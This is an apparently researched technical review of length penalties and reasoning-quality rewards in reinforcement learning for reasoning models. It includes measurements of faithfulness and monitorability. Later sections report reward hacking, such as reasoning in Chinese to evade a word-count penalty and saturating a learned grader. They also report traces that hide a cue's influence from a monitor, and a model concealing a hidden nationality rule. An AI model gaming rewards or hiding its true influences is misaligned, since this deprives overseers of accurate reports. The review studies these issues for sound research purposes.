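Dr. GRPO's supporters call the undivided loss unbiased, meaning that on average it pushes the model towards higher rewards. Outputs should then grow only if longer ones score better. Long wrong answers also have more influence, which pushes the model towards shorter outputs. Tang and colleagues say instead that the undivided loss itself favours length, because the model learns that writing more is a safe way to earn rewards.

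Their evidence for this is that the model wrote longer and longer answers to easy questions, which it got right on the first attempt. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens also nearly doubled the average output length for only a slightly higher reward. The extra length is wasteful, but it doesn't prove that the loss is biased. When every answer in a group is right, the correctness reward gives the model no reason to stay brief, and a habit of writing more on hard questions could easily spread to easy ones.

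The setups also differ in ways that could affect the result.

| | Dr. GRPO | Ring-Zero, second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7-billion-parameter base model | Trillion-parameter model that already wrote long traces |
| Problem to solve | Wrong answers growing | All answers growing |
| Division by length | Removed | Restored |
| Division by standard deviation | Removed | Kept |

The flat average with the division fits both accounts, because right answers could be shrinking while wrong ones grow. Plotting length separately for right and wrong answers would be a better test. The same curves can help a developer find out why outputs are growing. If mainly the wrong answers are growing, the division by length is a likely cause. If right answers to easy questions are growing too, restoring the division may help.

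DAPO offers a third method, which adds up the token contributions of the whole group and divides by the group's total length, so every token in the group has the same weight. The researchers found that dividing each answer separately penalized gibberish and repetition too weakly in very long outputs. Changing the loss raised accuracy only from 41% to 42%, but they say it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. They had already added the ramp near the limit, which Ring-Zero lacked.

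DAPO and Ring-Zero both call their loss "token-level", but Ring-Zero's has no division. Verma recommends Dr. GRPO when outputs grow longer but accuracy does not improve. This is reasonable advice if the training library divides each answer's loss by its length, but some libraries already leave that division out, so the developer should check the code first.

Ring-Zero also became more concise without a change to the reward or the loss. Between the two stages of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues took the shortest correct answer to each question, had the model find and remove redundant parts, and trained the original base model on the shortened answers. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1%. The second stage then raised it to 92.5%.

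### Budgets that depend on difficulty

A single limit has to be long enough for the hardest question. Tang and colleagues estimate that 67.6% of problems in real-world mathematical data need no more than 4,000 tokens. In the third stage of Ring-Zero's training, they sorted questions into three difficulty levels and gave each level its own system prompt and token limit. The limits were 4,000 for Low, 16,000 for Medium and 64,000 for High, although the paper's results give High's limit as 128,000. The table shows the final model's accuracy on two competitions and a set of olympiad problems.

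| Setting | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% | 70.8% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 72.7% |

Going from Low to Medium uses about 5,700 more tokens and adds 22 points on AIME 2026. Going from Medium to High uses another 12,700 tokens and adds 0.6 points on AIME 2026, or 4.3 on the harder HMMT. Medium is probably the better default for most mathematics questions.

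Training all three settings together lowered the model's best scores. With the same extended context, the second-stage model had scored 93.2% on AIME 2026 and 81.0% on HMMT, higher than the final model's High setting on both. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of very long training examples and to interference from the shorter settings. The Low setting may also score worse than it could, because the model practised it only on easy questions and the benchmarks are hard.

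Users must choose the setting through the system prompt, so someone still has to judge how hard a question is. L1 has the same limitation.

Zhang and Zuo adjust the size of the update instead of the budget. Their method multiplies the right answers' advantages by about 1.5 if only a quarter of the answers in a group are right, and by about 0.65 if seven out of eight are. This is meant to stop the model from perfecting short answers to easy questions at the expense of hard ones. For answers that score below average, the weight instead rises from about 0.5 on the hardest questions to 1.5 on the easiest. When every answer in a group is right, the longer ones score below average, so the method puts the most weight on discouraging them.

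In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a model to decide whether to reason. They first teach it two ways to begin after the opening think tag. One line break starts a reasoning trace, and two line breaks lead to an empty think block and a direct answer. The empty block lets the model skip reasoning with only a few tokens.

For each question, the software forces half of the rollouts to reason and half to answer directly. The reward is the number of correct answers in each half. The algorithm compares a question's direct answers with direct answers to the other questions in the batch, and does the same for reasoned answers. Training changes only the choice of line break.

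Suppose there are eight rollouts per question. Across the batch, direct answers are right 2 times out of 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and reasoned answers are right 3 times out of 4, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Question | Direct answers right | Advantage | Reasoned answers right | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 of 4 | +1.33 | 4 of 4 | +1.00 |
| Hard | 0 of 4 | −1.33 | 2 of 4 | −1.00 |

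If the model starts out equally likely to reason or not, training moves it towards direct answers on the easy question and towards reasoning on the hard one.

Kim and colleagues also multiply the reward for direct answers by a number slightly above 1, to give these answers a small preference. According to their formulas, this should have almost no effect. The algorithm standardises the rewards for direct answers separately, so a factor that applies to all of them cancels out. A developer who wants to favour brevity would have to add the preference after standardisation.

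Even before this training, the model's probability of choosing the direct mode was a useful guide to difficulty. On MATH500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 83.6% when it reasoned about every question. When it directly answered the 62 questions with the highest probabilities, it got 93.6% of those right and scored 83.8% overall. With a lower threshold, it answered 155 questions directly and its overall score fell to 82.2%. Kim and colleagues say the training takes about 2% of the resources that earlier adaptive methods needed. But choosing only between full reasoning and none doesn't help with questions that need a short trace.

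## What length rewards do to answers and reasoning

A developer who adds a length reward has to check what the model stopped writing, as well as how much, because a program that only counts tokens gives the same score to any two cuts of the same length. Removing a repeated calculation from an answer saves money without hurting the user, but removing a cooking time can ruin a recipe.

### Growth on easy questions

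Without a length reward, a model can keep writing longer answers to questions it already answers correctly. Tang and colleagues call this "length inertia". Their main evidence is that Ring-Zero's answers grew longer on questions it got right on its first attempt.

The measurement may exaggerate the growth because the set of questions seems to change during training. As the model improves, it starts to get harder questions right on the first attempt, and answers to those questions are naturally longer. Tracking a fixed set of easy questions from the start would rule this out.

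Average answer length nearly doubled when Tang and colleagues raised the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000. They also conclude from this that the model lengthens its answers to all questions to fill the space, but an average can't show that, since a minority of very long answers could account for most of the increase.

Later stages of training reversed the growth by using trimmed answers and dividing the loss by length. Afterwards, the trillion-parameter model averaged 6,368 tokens on the AIME problems that it and four other recent models all solved, less than half as many as the others.

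### Padding or useful detail

Longer answers can be better, so it is hard to judge a length reward by its effect on the score. In the how-to experiment by Chang and colleagues, adding the length reward cut Qwen3-8B's answers from 149 tokens to 97 and lowered the judge's pass rate from 67.00% to 48.62%. The 52 tokens it removed could have been padding, useful detail or both.

A separate format reward required the same number of steps as the reference, so the extra tokens probably made each step longer. In an eight-step recipe, 52 extra tokens come to six or seven per step, enough for a time or a temperature. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote that glazed nuts should cook on low heat until the glaze thickens. The reference called for 15 minutes on high with the lid on, then two to three hours on low with the lid off. The judge failed the model's version for leaving out the times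 and settings, so the extra words needed to include them would have been useful.

There are also good reasons to suspect padding. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.00, close to GPT 5 (67.99) and above Claude Opus 4.5 (64.26). Training directly on the task could explain some of this, but the judge was already known to favour wordier text.

The paper has enough data for a rough check. Chang and colleagues measured how the judge's verdicts varied with answer length in seven models without this training. For the same topic and number of steps, each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference raised the odds of passing by about 1.5%.

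Without the length reward, Qwen3-8B's answers went from 1.00 to 1.53 times the length of the reference, an increase of 53 percentage points. This should multiply the odds of passing by 1.015⁵³, or about 2.2. With the length reward, the odds were 48.62 to 51.38, or 0.95. Multiplying by 2.2 gives odds of about 2.08, or a pass rate of 67.6%. The table shows the same calculation for both models.

| Model | Score with length reward | Score predicted from the extra length | Actual score without length reward |
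|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.5 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 67.6 | 67.0 |

The longer answers did about as well with this judge as longer answers usually do, so length alone can explain the gap. But the calculation can't separate padding from detail. Longer answers from any model may pass more often partly because they include more of the times and quantities that matter.

Chang and colleagues used other judges to check only the models trained with the length reward. Qwen3-8B gained 10.1 points from that training according to the original judge, 8.8 according to GPT 5 and 8.0 according to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of that improvement therefore seems real, although GPT 5 is not fully independent, since the original judge was trained on GPT 5's verdicts. The runs without the length reward were preliminary, and only the original judge scored them.

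A developer could estimate how many points came from wordiness by having another model shorten the long answers without changing any instruction, then scoring them again and measuring the drop.

The length reward discourages useful detail almost as strongly as it discourages padding. If fixing a critical failure makes an answer grow to one and a half times the reference length, the length penalty cancels most of the point the answer gains from the judge. Allowing more than 20% above the reference length would leave room to add missing details.

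### Three ways to shorten reasoning

Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran the largest comparison of length rewards covered here. They applied the cut-off, the prompt target (L1) and the group comparison to each of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think, using about 2,200 maths problems, which produced nine trained models. They tested each of the three L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, bringing the total to 15 settings.

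The table shows accuracy on MATH500, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. The L1 figures for Qwen3-8B come from only 100 of the 500 questions.

| Length reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% (4,406) | 89% (5,497) | 92% (5,050) |
| Cut-off | 91% (1,781) | 93% (1,061) | 93% (3,410) |
| Group comparison | 91% (855) | 90% (893) | 90% (1,467) |
| Target of 512 | 68% (347) | 69% (436) | 68% (1,231) |
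| Target of 1,000 | 70% (429) | 75% (752) | 71% (1,292) |
| Target of 3,000 | 87% (2,687) | 87% (2,474) | 67% (1,422) |

On maths problems, the group comparison removed between 71% and 84% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by at most two points. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the cut-off and the group comparison lowered accuracy by between one and four points, so the maths results alone slightly understate the loss.

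L1 did much worse at short targets. Some loss is expected when a model has only a few hundred tokens for a hard problem, but that doesn't explain Olmo's results, because Olmo barely responded to its target. It wrote 1,231 tokens when the prompt asked for 512 and 1,422 when it asked for 3,000. With the group comparison, Olmo wrote a similar amount, 1,467 tokens, and scored 90% instead of 67%. L1 training seems to have damaged Olmo in some way other than shortening its reasoning, which matters because Olmo's L1 settings also had the largest losses of faithfulness.

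### Whether a trace helps predict the model

Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe a trace as faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that computation directly, so they tested something related: whether the trace helps an observer predict how the model will answer a similar question. The test works like this:

1. The model reads a question, such as whether a patient with certain characteristics has diabetes, and writes a trace and an answer.
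2. A second model, the predictor, reads the question and answer but not the trace. It predicts how the first model will answer for a similar patient.
3. The predictor makes the prediction again with access to the trace.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's real answer for the similar patient.

With a₀ as the predictor's accuracy without the trace and a₁ as its accuracy with it, the score is:

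Faithfulness = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the trace provides. For Olmo before length training, three predictors were right 64.2% of the time without the trace and 77.9% with it. The trace added 13.7 points out of a possible 35.8, for a score of 38.4%. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it added 7.4 points out of a possible 35.0, for a score of 21.3%.

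The questions came from seven datasets. Six involve predicting something about a person, such as their income or whether they will leave their job, and the seventh involves choosing which group of people a self-driving car should spare. The table gives the overall scores.

| Length reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| Cut-off | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
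| Group comparison | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| Target of 512 | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| Target of 1,000 | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| Target of 3,000 | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. This count overstates the harm of length rewards in general, because eight of the 11 falls come from just three models trained with L1. The cut-off lowered faithfulness significantly only on Qwen3-4B. It caused no loss on Qwen3-8B or on Olmo, whose traces became 29% shorter.

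The group comparison gave the most varied results. On Qwen3-4B, it shortened traces by 75% and lowered faithfulness by almost ten points. On Qwen3-8B, it shortened traces by 65%, and faithfulness rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. The confidence intervals for the two Qwen3-8B figures overlap, so this rise is less certain than the largest falls. Still, there is no sign that the shorter traces were less useful on that model.

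### Why inconsistent answers lower the score

A trace can't help anyone predict a model that answers at random. If a model answers yes to a question 60% of the time and no otherwise, even an ideal predictor will be right only 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found this limit by sampling ten answers to each question and scoring an imaginary predictor that always chose the most common one.

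Their diabetes example shows how this affects the score. Before length training, Olmo based its decisions almost entirely on the patient's glucose level. It answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. It named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces, so a predictor that read them could do very well.

After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, the traces still presented raised glucose as the main risk factor. The model answered yes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. The traces therefore still described the general tendency, but they gave little indication of how the model would answer for a prediabetic patient. The share of answers that matched the model's most common one fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and faithfulness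 fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimate how much of each loss comes from inconsistency by assuming that the score from a trace stays at the same fraction of the best possible score. For example, Qwen3-4B originally scored 32.7% when the best possible score was 64.0%, which is a fraction of 51%. The group comparison lowered the best possible score to 49.2%, and 51% of that is about 25.1%. Inconsistency alone would therefore have lowered the score by 7.6 points, about four fifths of the actual loss.

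By this estimate, inconsistency explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell. The clearest exceptions are Qwen3-4B with targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, where it explains only about a quarter. In those settings, the traces themselves probably became less informative.

Across all 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in trace length (0.46). Shortening traces can also make a model more consistent. On a bank marketing task, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and faithfulness rose by around 20 points. A developer can easily check consistency by sampling several answers to each question before and after training, and the result is useful even if nobody reads the traces.

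Even before length training, reading the traces made predictions worse when the similar question led the model to a different answer. This is more troubling for anyone who uses traces to find out what would change a decision. In one example, two patients differed only in their genetic risk, and Olmo answered no for the first and yes for the second. In its trace for the first patient, Olmo had dismissed genetic risk and focused on glucose. All three predictors that read this trace wrongly predicted another no, while the three that hadn't read it correctly predicted yes.

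On questions like these, the original traces lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. In 10 of the 15 settings, length training lowered it by another 3 to 8 points. The overall score partly hides this problem because it also includes the questions where the answer stayed the same.

### Whether a trace reveals an influence

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured monitorability, or whether someone reading only the trace can tell that a particular influence changed the answer. They added a cue to the prompt, checked whether it changed the model's answer, and asked another language model, the monitor, whether the trace revealed the cue's influence.

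They used two kinds of cue. One indicated the user's opinions, in a short profile or in material such as emails, to test whether the model would adjust its advice to please the user. The other was a misleading sentence added to a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer.

The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the monitor's success at catching influenced answers with its success at avoiding false alarms:

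Monitorability = TPR × √(TNR₁ × TNR₂)

TPR is the adjusted rate at which the monitor catches influenced answers. TNR₁ is the share of outputs the monitor correctly clears when the prompt has no cue. TNR₂ is the same share when the prompt has a cue but the model doesn't give the suggested answer.

The adjustment is necessary because a model may give the suggested answer even without the cue. Suppose it gives that answer 60% of the time with the cue and 20% without it. At least two thirds of the suggested answers are then due to the cue, so a monitor that flags half of them has an adjusted rate of 0.5 / 0.67, or 0.75. If the monitor correctly clears 90% and 80% of the two groups of other outputs, the score is 0.75 × √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.64.

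Monitorability fell less than faithfulness. For cues about the user's opinions, monitorability was at most 0.08 below the original model's in every setting, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still began by summarising the user's views and relating the answer to them, which takes only a sentence.

For medical cues, the score fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but the 512-token target lowered it by more than 0.2 on all three models. On Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss depended on how far training had shortened the traces from their original length. Olmo's traces with the 512-token target were longer than Qwen3-8B's with the cut-off, but Olmo scored only 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

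The method of shortening may matter as well as the amount. On MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-4B's average length didn't differ greatly between the two methods, at 490 tokens after training with the group comparison and 399 with the 512-token target. The 512-token target also reduced accuracy much more, so we can't conclude from these results that brevity alone made the influence harder to detect.

The traces concealed the influence of the medical cues in two ways. With the 512-token target, Qwen3-8B often left the cue out. The monitor judged that the model's trace had ignored the cue in 40% of the answers that followed it, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with its own medical argument. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. The monitor's instructions say that a trace fails to reveal the cue's influence if it mentions the cue only as a final check,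 so some of these traces would still have alerted a careful human reader.

A model can reveal an influence in its reasoning trace and still let it affect the answer. Length training didn't make the models more likely to adjust their advice to the user's opinions, but it made some of them more susceptible to medical cues. A claim about which diagnosis is most frequent raised Olmo's probability of giving the suggested answer by 25 percentage points before training with the group comparison and by 39 points after.

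All of these tests used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on single questions. The researchers also tried SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which a model secretly pursues a second goal during a long task, but even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough to test.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of monitorability. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on it, although their models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks that penalized only length above a fixed limit.

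The Chinese loophole probably depends on how the program counts words. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces can count a whole sentence as one word:

```python
len("先算二加二等于四".split())   # 1
```

Counting tokens instead would make this much less rewarding.

### Deleting text that adds nothing

A developer can also choose which text to remove. Ordinary GRPO reinforces everything in a correct answer, including repetition and pointless checks. *CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) deletes the repetition and pointless checks before the model learns from the answer.

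One method samples answers in the usual way, then has a second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, edit the correct ones. The editor deletes repetition, unreadable or irrelevant text, and reasoning that continues after the solution has been found. It isn't supposed to reword or reorder anything. If the edited version still has the right answer, the method uses it to update the model being trained.

In one example, the model correctly worked out that the answer was 6 and then checked it with a short Python program. The program printed "False" because of a rounding error. The model tried to fix the check, failed again, and derived the same answer by hand. The editor removed the failed checks and cut the response from 3,566 characters to 1,348.

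The loss has a second part based on direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training on pairs of outputs. With σ as a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β and λ as constants, it is:

L = L_edited + λ · L_DPO

L_DPO = −log σ(β · [log P(original) − log P(edited)])

The DPO loss gets smaller as the original answer becomes more likely relative to the edited one, so this term pulls the model back towards its own longer text. The paper's mathematical appendix treats the term as a restraint on the main update, but the introduction wrongly presents it as a preference for the edited answer.

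The experiments fit the formula. Removing the DPO term gave the shortest answers but lower accuracy on most benchmarks, while increasing its weight from 0.05 to 0.2 kept answers longer. Anyone implementing the method from the paper's description may therefore want to check the sign of this term first.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two 7-billion-parameter models. They added it to GRPO alone and to three methods that already limited length: DAPO, which penalises answers near the length limit; ThinkPrune, which cuts off long answers; and Training Efficient, which compares the lengths of sampled answers. The table shows accuracy and output length averaged over five maths benchmarks.

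| Model and method | Accuracy without CLORE | Accuracy with CLORE | Tokens without CLORE | Tokens with CLORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, GRPO | 52.2% | 52.3% | 3,081 | 2,460 |
| DeepSeek distilled, DAPO | 53.0% | 51.3% | 2,461 | 1,966 |
| DeepSeek distilled, Training Efficient | 51.7% | 51.6% | 2,816 | 2,640 |
| DeepSeek distilled, ThinkPrune | 50.3% | 52.1% | 2,723 | 2,302 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GRPO | 43.8% | 45.7% | 963 | 597 |
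| Qwen2.5-Math, DAPO | 33.3% | 44.0% | 605 | 568 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, Training Efficient | 38.4% | 37.4% | 347 | 257 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, ThinkPrune | 44.1% | 43.3% | 755 | 547 |

Average length fell in all eight comparisons, by between 6% and 38%. Accuracy rose in four and fell in four, mostly by less than two points. The exception is DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math, which gained more than ten points. Without CLORE, DAPO had done much worse than plain GRPO there, so the gain may be due more to a weak baseline than to the editing.

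Wu and colleagues also found that training Qwen2.5-Math with GRPO alone made its outputs more repetitive, and that adding CLORE reduced the repetition. With CLORE, the model also wrote less after reaching its answer and produced less unreadable text, as judged by several commercial models. A smaller editor with 1.7 billion parameters worked nearly as well as the original.

The method edits only correct answers, which is risky because a check that confirms a correct answer looks unnecessary afterwards. The editor deleted such a check in another of the paper's examples. The same check might have caught a mistake on a different problem, but the method never learns from those cases. Accuracy fell in five of the eight comparisons on AIME 2025, where checking could be especially valuable. The average change was less than half a point, so the experiments don't show whether deleting these checks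 is a real problem.

The editor could also remove text that matters to a monitor. A remark about a user's opinion doesn't help solve a problem, so an editor told to delete irrelevant text might remove the only sign that the opinion influenced the answer. Wu and colleagues tested only mathematics and didn't measure faithfulness or monitorability.

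## Scoring the quality of the reasoning

CLORE's editor must identify useless text in a trace before deleting it. A reward for reasoning quality turns the same kind of assessment into a number. The program can calculate this number by counting features of the text, using a model trained to grade individual steps, prompting a general language model to grade the trace, or testing whether the trace affects the answer. These methods require different amounts of computation, and each gives the model being trained a different way to raise its score without reasoning better.

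### Markers, repetition and language

Counting is the cheapest method. Open-R1 has a reward that looks for signs of step-by-step reasoning, such as "Step 1:", bullet points and the words "First," and "Finally,". Each sign earns a third of a point, up to one point in total:

```python
STEP = r"(Step \d+:|^\d+\.|\n-|\n\*|First,|Second,|Next,|Finally,)"

def step_reward(text):
    return min(1.0, len(re.findall(STEP, text)) / 3)
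```

An output that reads "First, 7. Next, 7. Finally, 7." earns the full point, while a sound proof in ordinary paragraphs can earn nothing. The pattern also misses most numbered lists because, without Python's MULTILINE flag, the caret matches only at the very start of the output.

Open-R1 also has a penalty for repetition. The program lists every run of n consecutive words and compares the number of distinct runs with the total. With P as the largest possible penalty:

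R = −P · (1 − distinct runs / all runs)

With runs of three words, "check it again check it again check it again" contains seven runs but only three distinct ones, so it loses 4/7 of P. "Check it again, verify it once more, test the result another time" is just as redundant but loses nothing. The penalty can therefore stop a model from looping, but not from padding its reasoning with reworded repetition.

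Under DeepSeek-R1's language-consistency reward, a trace with 190 English words and 10 Chinese ones scores 0.95. The easiest way to raise this score is to write entirely in English, which is what DeepSeek wanted, so the main drawback was a slight drop in performance. Splitting text at spaces would weaken this reward too, since a long Chinese sentence would count as one word, and a trace with 95 English words and one such sentence would score 95/96.

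Rules do worse when they have to check what the reasoning concludes. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (*CLARITY*, 2025) trained models on multiple-choice questions, aiming for the trace to agree with the final answer. When they used regular expressions to check this, answer accuracy fell by 11.4%. The model wrote short responses in the fixed wording that the patterns could recognise.

### Grading each step

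A process reward model scores the individual steps of a trace, so it can distinguish a good start from the error that follows it. Training one requires a label for each step. People can write the labels, or a program can estimate them by cutting a trace after a step, having a model finish the solution several times, and recording how often the result is right.

Suppose it samples eight continuations after each of three steps:

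| Cut after | Continuations that reach the right answer |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 of 8 |
| Step 2 | 6 of 8 |
| Step 3 | 1 of 8 |

Reasoning steps can be labelled by having a model continue from each step several times and recording how often it reaches the correct answer. If the success rate drops sharply after step 3, that step probably contains an error. At eight continuations per step, a trace of 20 steps needs 160 extra outputs, so labelling takes a lot of compute even without human annotators. The success rate is also an imperfect measure of whether a step is sound, because a capable model may recover from a false step, and a true but irrelevant step leaves the rate unchanged.

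DeepSeek decided against process reward models for R1 for three reasons. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Automatic labels were not accurate enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a learned grader makes reward hacking more likely, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the training process.

*The Imitation Game* (2026) addresses the first problem by instructing the model to put an explicit marker before each step. But the two existing process reward models it tested had been trained only on mathematics, which limited their usefulness on other kinds of reasoning.

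Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, avoided step labels by training a model to grade the whole trace. They had a 32-billion-parameter model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce improved and damaged versions of it. The improved versions removed redundancy or clarified a transition, and the damaged ones contained a factual error or a logical gap. The grader learned from pairs in which one version should be better. With s as its score and σ as the function from the CLORE loss, the loss for each pair was:

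L = −log σ(s(better) − s(worse))

If the grader gives a score of 2 to the better trace and 1 to the worse one, the loss is 0.31. If it reverses the scores, the loss is 1.31.

The researchers tested their 7-billion-parameter grader on 219 pairs of real traces that they had checked by hand. It chose the better trace 62.6% of the time, up from 53.8% before training, while guessing would give 50%. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored only 66.9%, so ranking traces by quality is hard even for strong models.

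When Fan and colleagues simply added the grader's score to the rewards for format and passing tests, that score rose to nearly 1.0, its maximum, within 50 steps, while the model's programming performance stagnated. This is the reward hacking that DeepSeek was worried about.

### Asking another model for a verdict

An LLM judge needs no special training. The developer gives it a rubric, such as whether each step follows from the previous ones and whether the facts are right, and the judge returns a score. The main drawback is the number of calls. R1-Zero's training run produced about 5.3 million rollouts, and a judge would have had to score each one at least once. Fan and colleagues rejected this approach for that reason, and because language models are poor at giving consistent numerical scores for subtle differences in quality.

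A small judge takes less compute to run, but it may lack the knowledge needed to find the errors. Lin and colleagues used a general 7-billion-parameter model to reward only error-free responses in law and medicine. The model trained this way did no better than one trained on correct answers alone.

They then gave the same judge an easier task. It read the question and the trace, but not the final answer, and named the options the trace endorsed. This requires no legal knowledge, only the ability to understand sentences such as "option B is invalid". The program then compared these options with the model's answer.

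Every mismatch cost the model a point, as did a trace in which the judge couldn't find clear verdicts. A correct answer earned a point, which gave these totals for well-formatted outputs:

| Answer | Trace agrees with it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 1 |
| Right | No | 0 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0 |
| Wrong | No | −1 |

The check addressed a problem found in a pilot study on legal questions, where ordinary training had increased contradictions between reasoning and answer from 7% to 31% of responses. The next table gives averages for law and medicine, all for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

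| Training | Right answer | Trace agrees | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 90.5% | 35.5% |
| Right answers only | 61.1% | 75.3% | 51.4% |
| 7B judge looking for any error | 57.8% | 82.3% | 51.1% |
| Consistency check | 59.3% | 91.6% | 56.0% |
| Consistency check and reworked questions | 61.3% | 91.8% | 58.9% |

The paper's abstract reports a 7.5% improvement in final accuracy, but that figure comes from the last column. The full method raised ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 points. The consistency check alone made traces agree with answers but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points. Qualified experts rated 50 responses in each field and found the reasoning slightly more correct, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.3.

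The size of the judge mattered a great deal. Lin and colleagues measured how many inconsistencies smaller models detected, treating DeepSeek-V3's verdicts as correct. The last column shows the average reward that a correct answer with a contradictory reasoning trace would earn at each model's detection rate.

| Judge | Inconsistencies detected | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 21% | 0.79 |
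| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 0.06 |

These rates are approximate because DeepSeek-V3's verdicts correlated with a human annotator's at only 0.61, but a developer can run the same test on any judge before training.

With the 1.5B judge, the trained model wrote simpler and more superficial reasoning. The penalty for unclear verdicts probably contributed, because a judge that cannot follow a long argument deducts a point from it. Even the 7B judge had this effect when Lin and colleagues used it from the start. They therefore began with a stage of about 15 steps in which they used regular expressions to reward the model for discussing one option at a time. They dropped that rule once the judge could read the traces easily. Running the judge lengthened each training step from 2 minutes to about 3.5.

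### Why good text can satisfy the judge

All of these graders score only the text, not the computation that produced the answer. If a model reaches an answer one way and writes a plausible argument for it based on something else, the grader cannot directly detect the mismatch. The loan model described earlier did something like this when it followed a hidden rule about nationality but wrote about other attributes in its traces.

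*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that shows how convincing such a trace can look. The problem is to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5.

After ordinary training on hard mathematics problems, the model's trace gave one corner correctly but then described the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. The shape is wrong, but half of 6 × 1.5 is 4.5, which is the correct answer. A correctness reward would give this output full marks, and so would a consistency check, because the trace agrees with the answer. A judge with a rubric would have to redo the geometry to catch the mistake.

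The example doesn't show how the model reached 4.5. It may have reasoned from the false triangle and reached 4.5 by luck, or it may have produced 4.5 first and then written reasoning to match. Telling these apart requires an experiment on the model.

### Testing what the trace does

Yu and colleagues propose two such tests. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the trace. The program cuts the trace after its first k tokens, forces the model to answer, and records the probability p_k of the answer that the model originally gave. It compares this with p_T, the probability after the full trace of T tokens, and averages the differences:

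CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T), for k from 1 to T

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a single probability, and with logarithms to base 2, it is:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the full trace. The score depends on when the probability reaches that level:

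| Probability of the answer | CIR |
|---|---|
| 0.9 from the start | 0 |
| 0.1 for the first half of the trace, then 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 for the first nine tenths, then 0.9 | 0.48 |

The score comes from repeating the loan study's forced-answer test at many points in the trace. A score near 0 means the model's answer was effectively fixed before it started reasoning.

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether somebody else could follow the trace to an answer. The program deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the trace. A verifier, GPT-4o mini in most of the experiments, then answers twice, once from the question and trace and once from the trace alone. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

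The SR formula has two gaps worth closing in an implementation. First, the verifier may reply that it found no answer, and two such replies count as a match. Second, the formula compares the verifier's answers only with each other, so a trace can score 1 even if it leads to an answer different from the model's. The program could also require both verifier answers to match the model's.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only the final answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In a run with a Llama model, the trace for one type of logic puzzle ended up as "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt, which would have passed a check for think tags.

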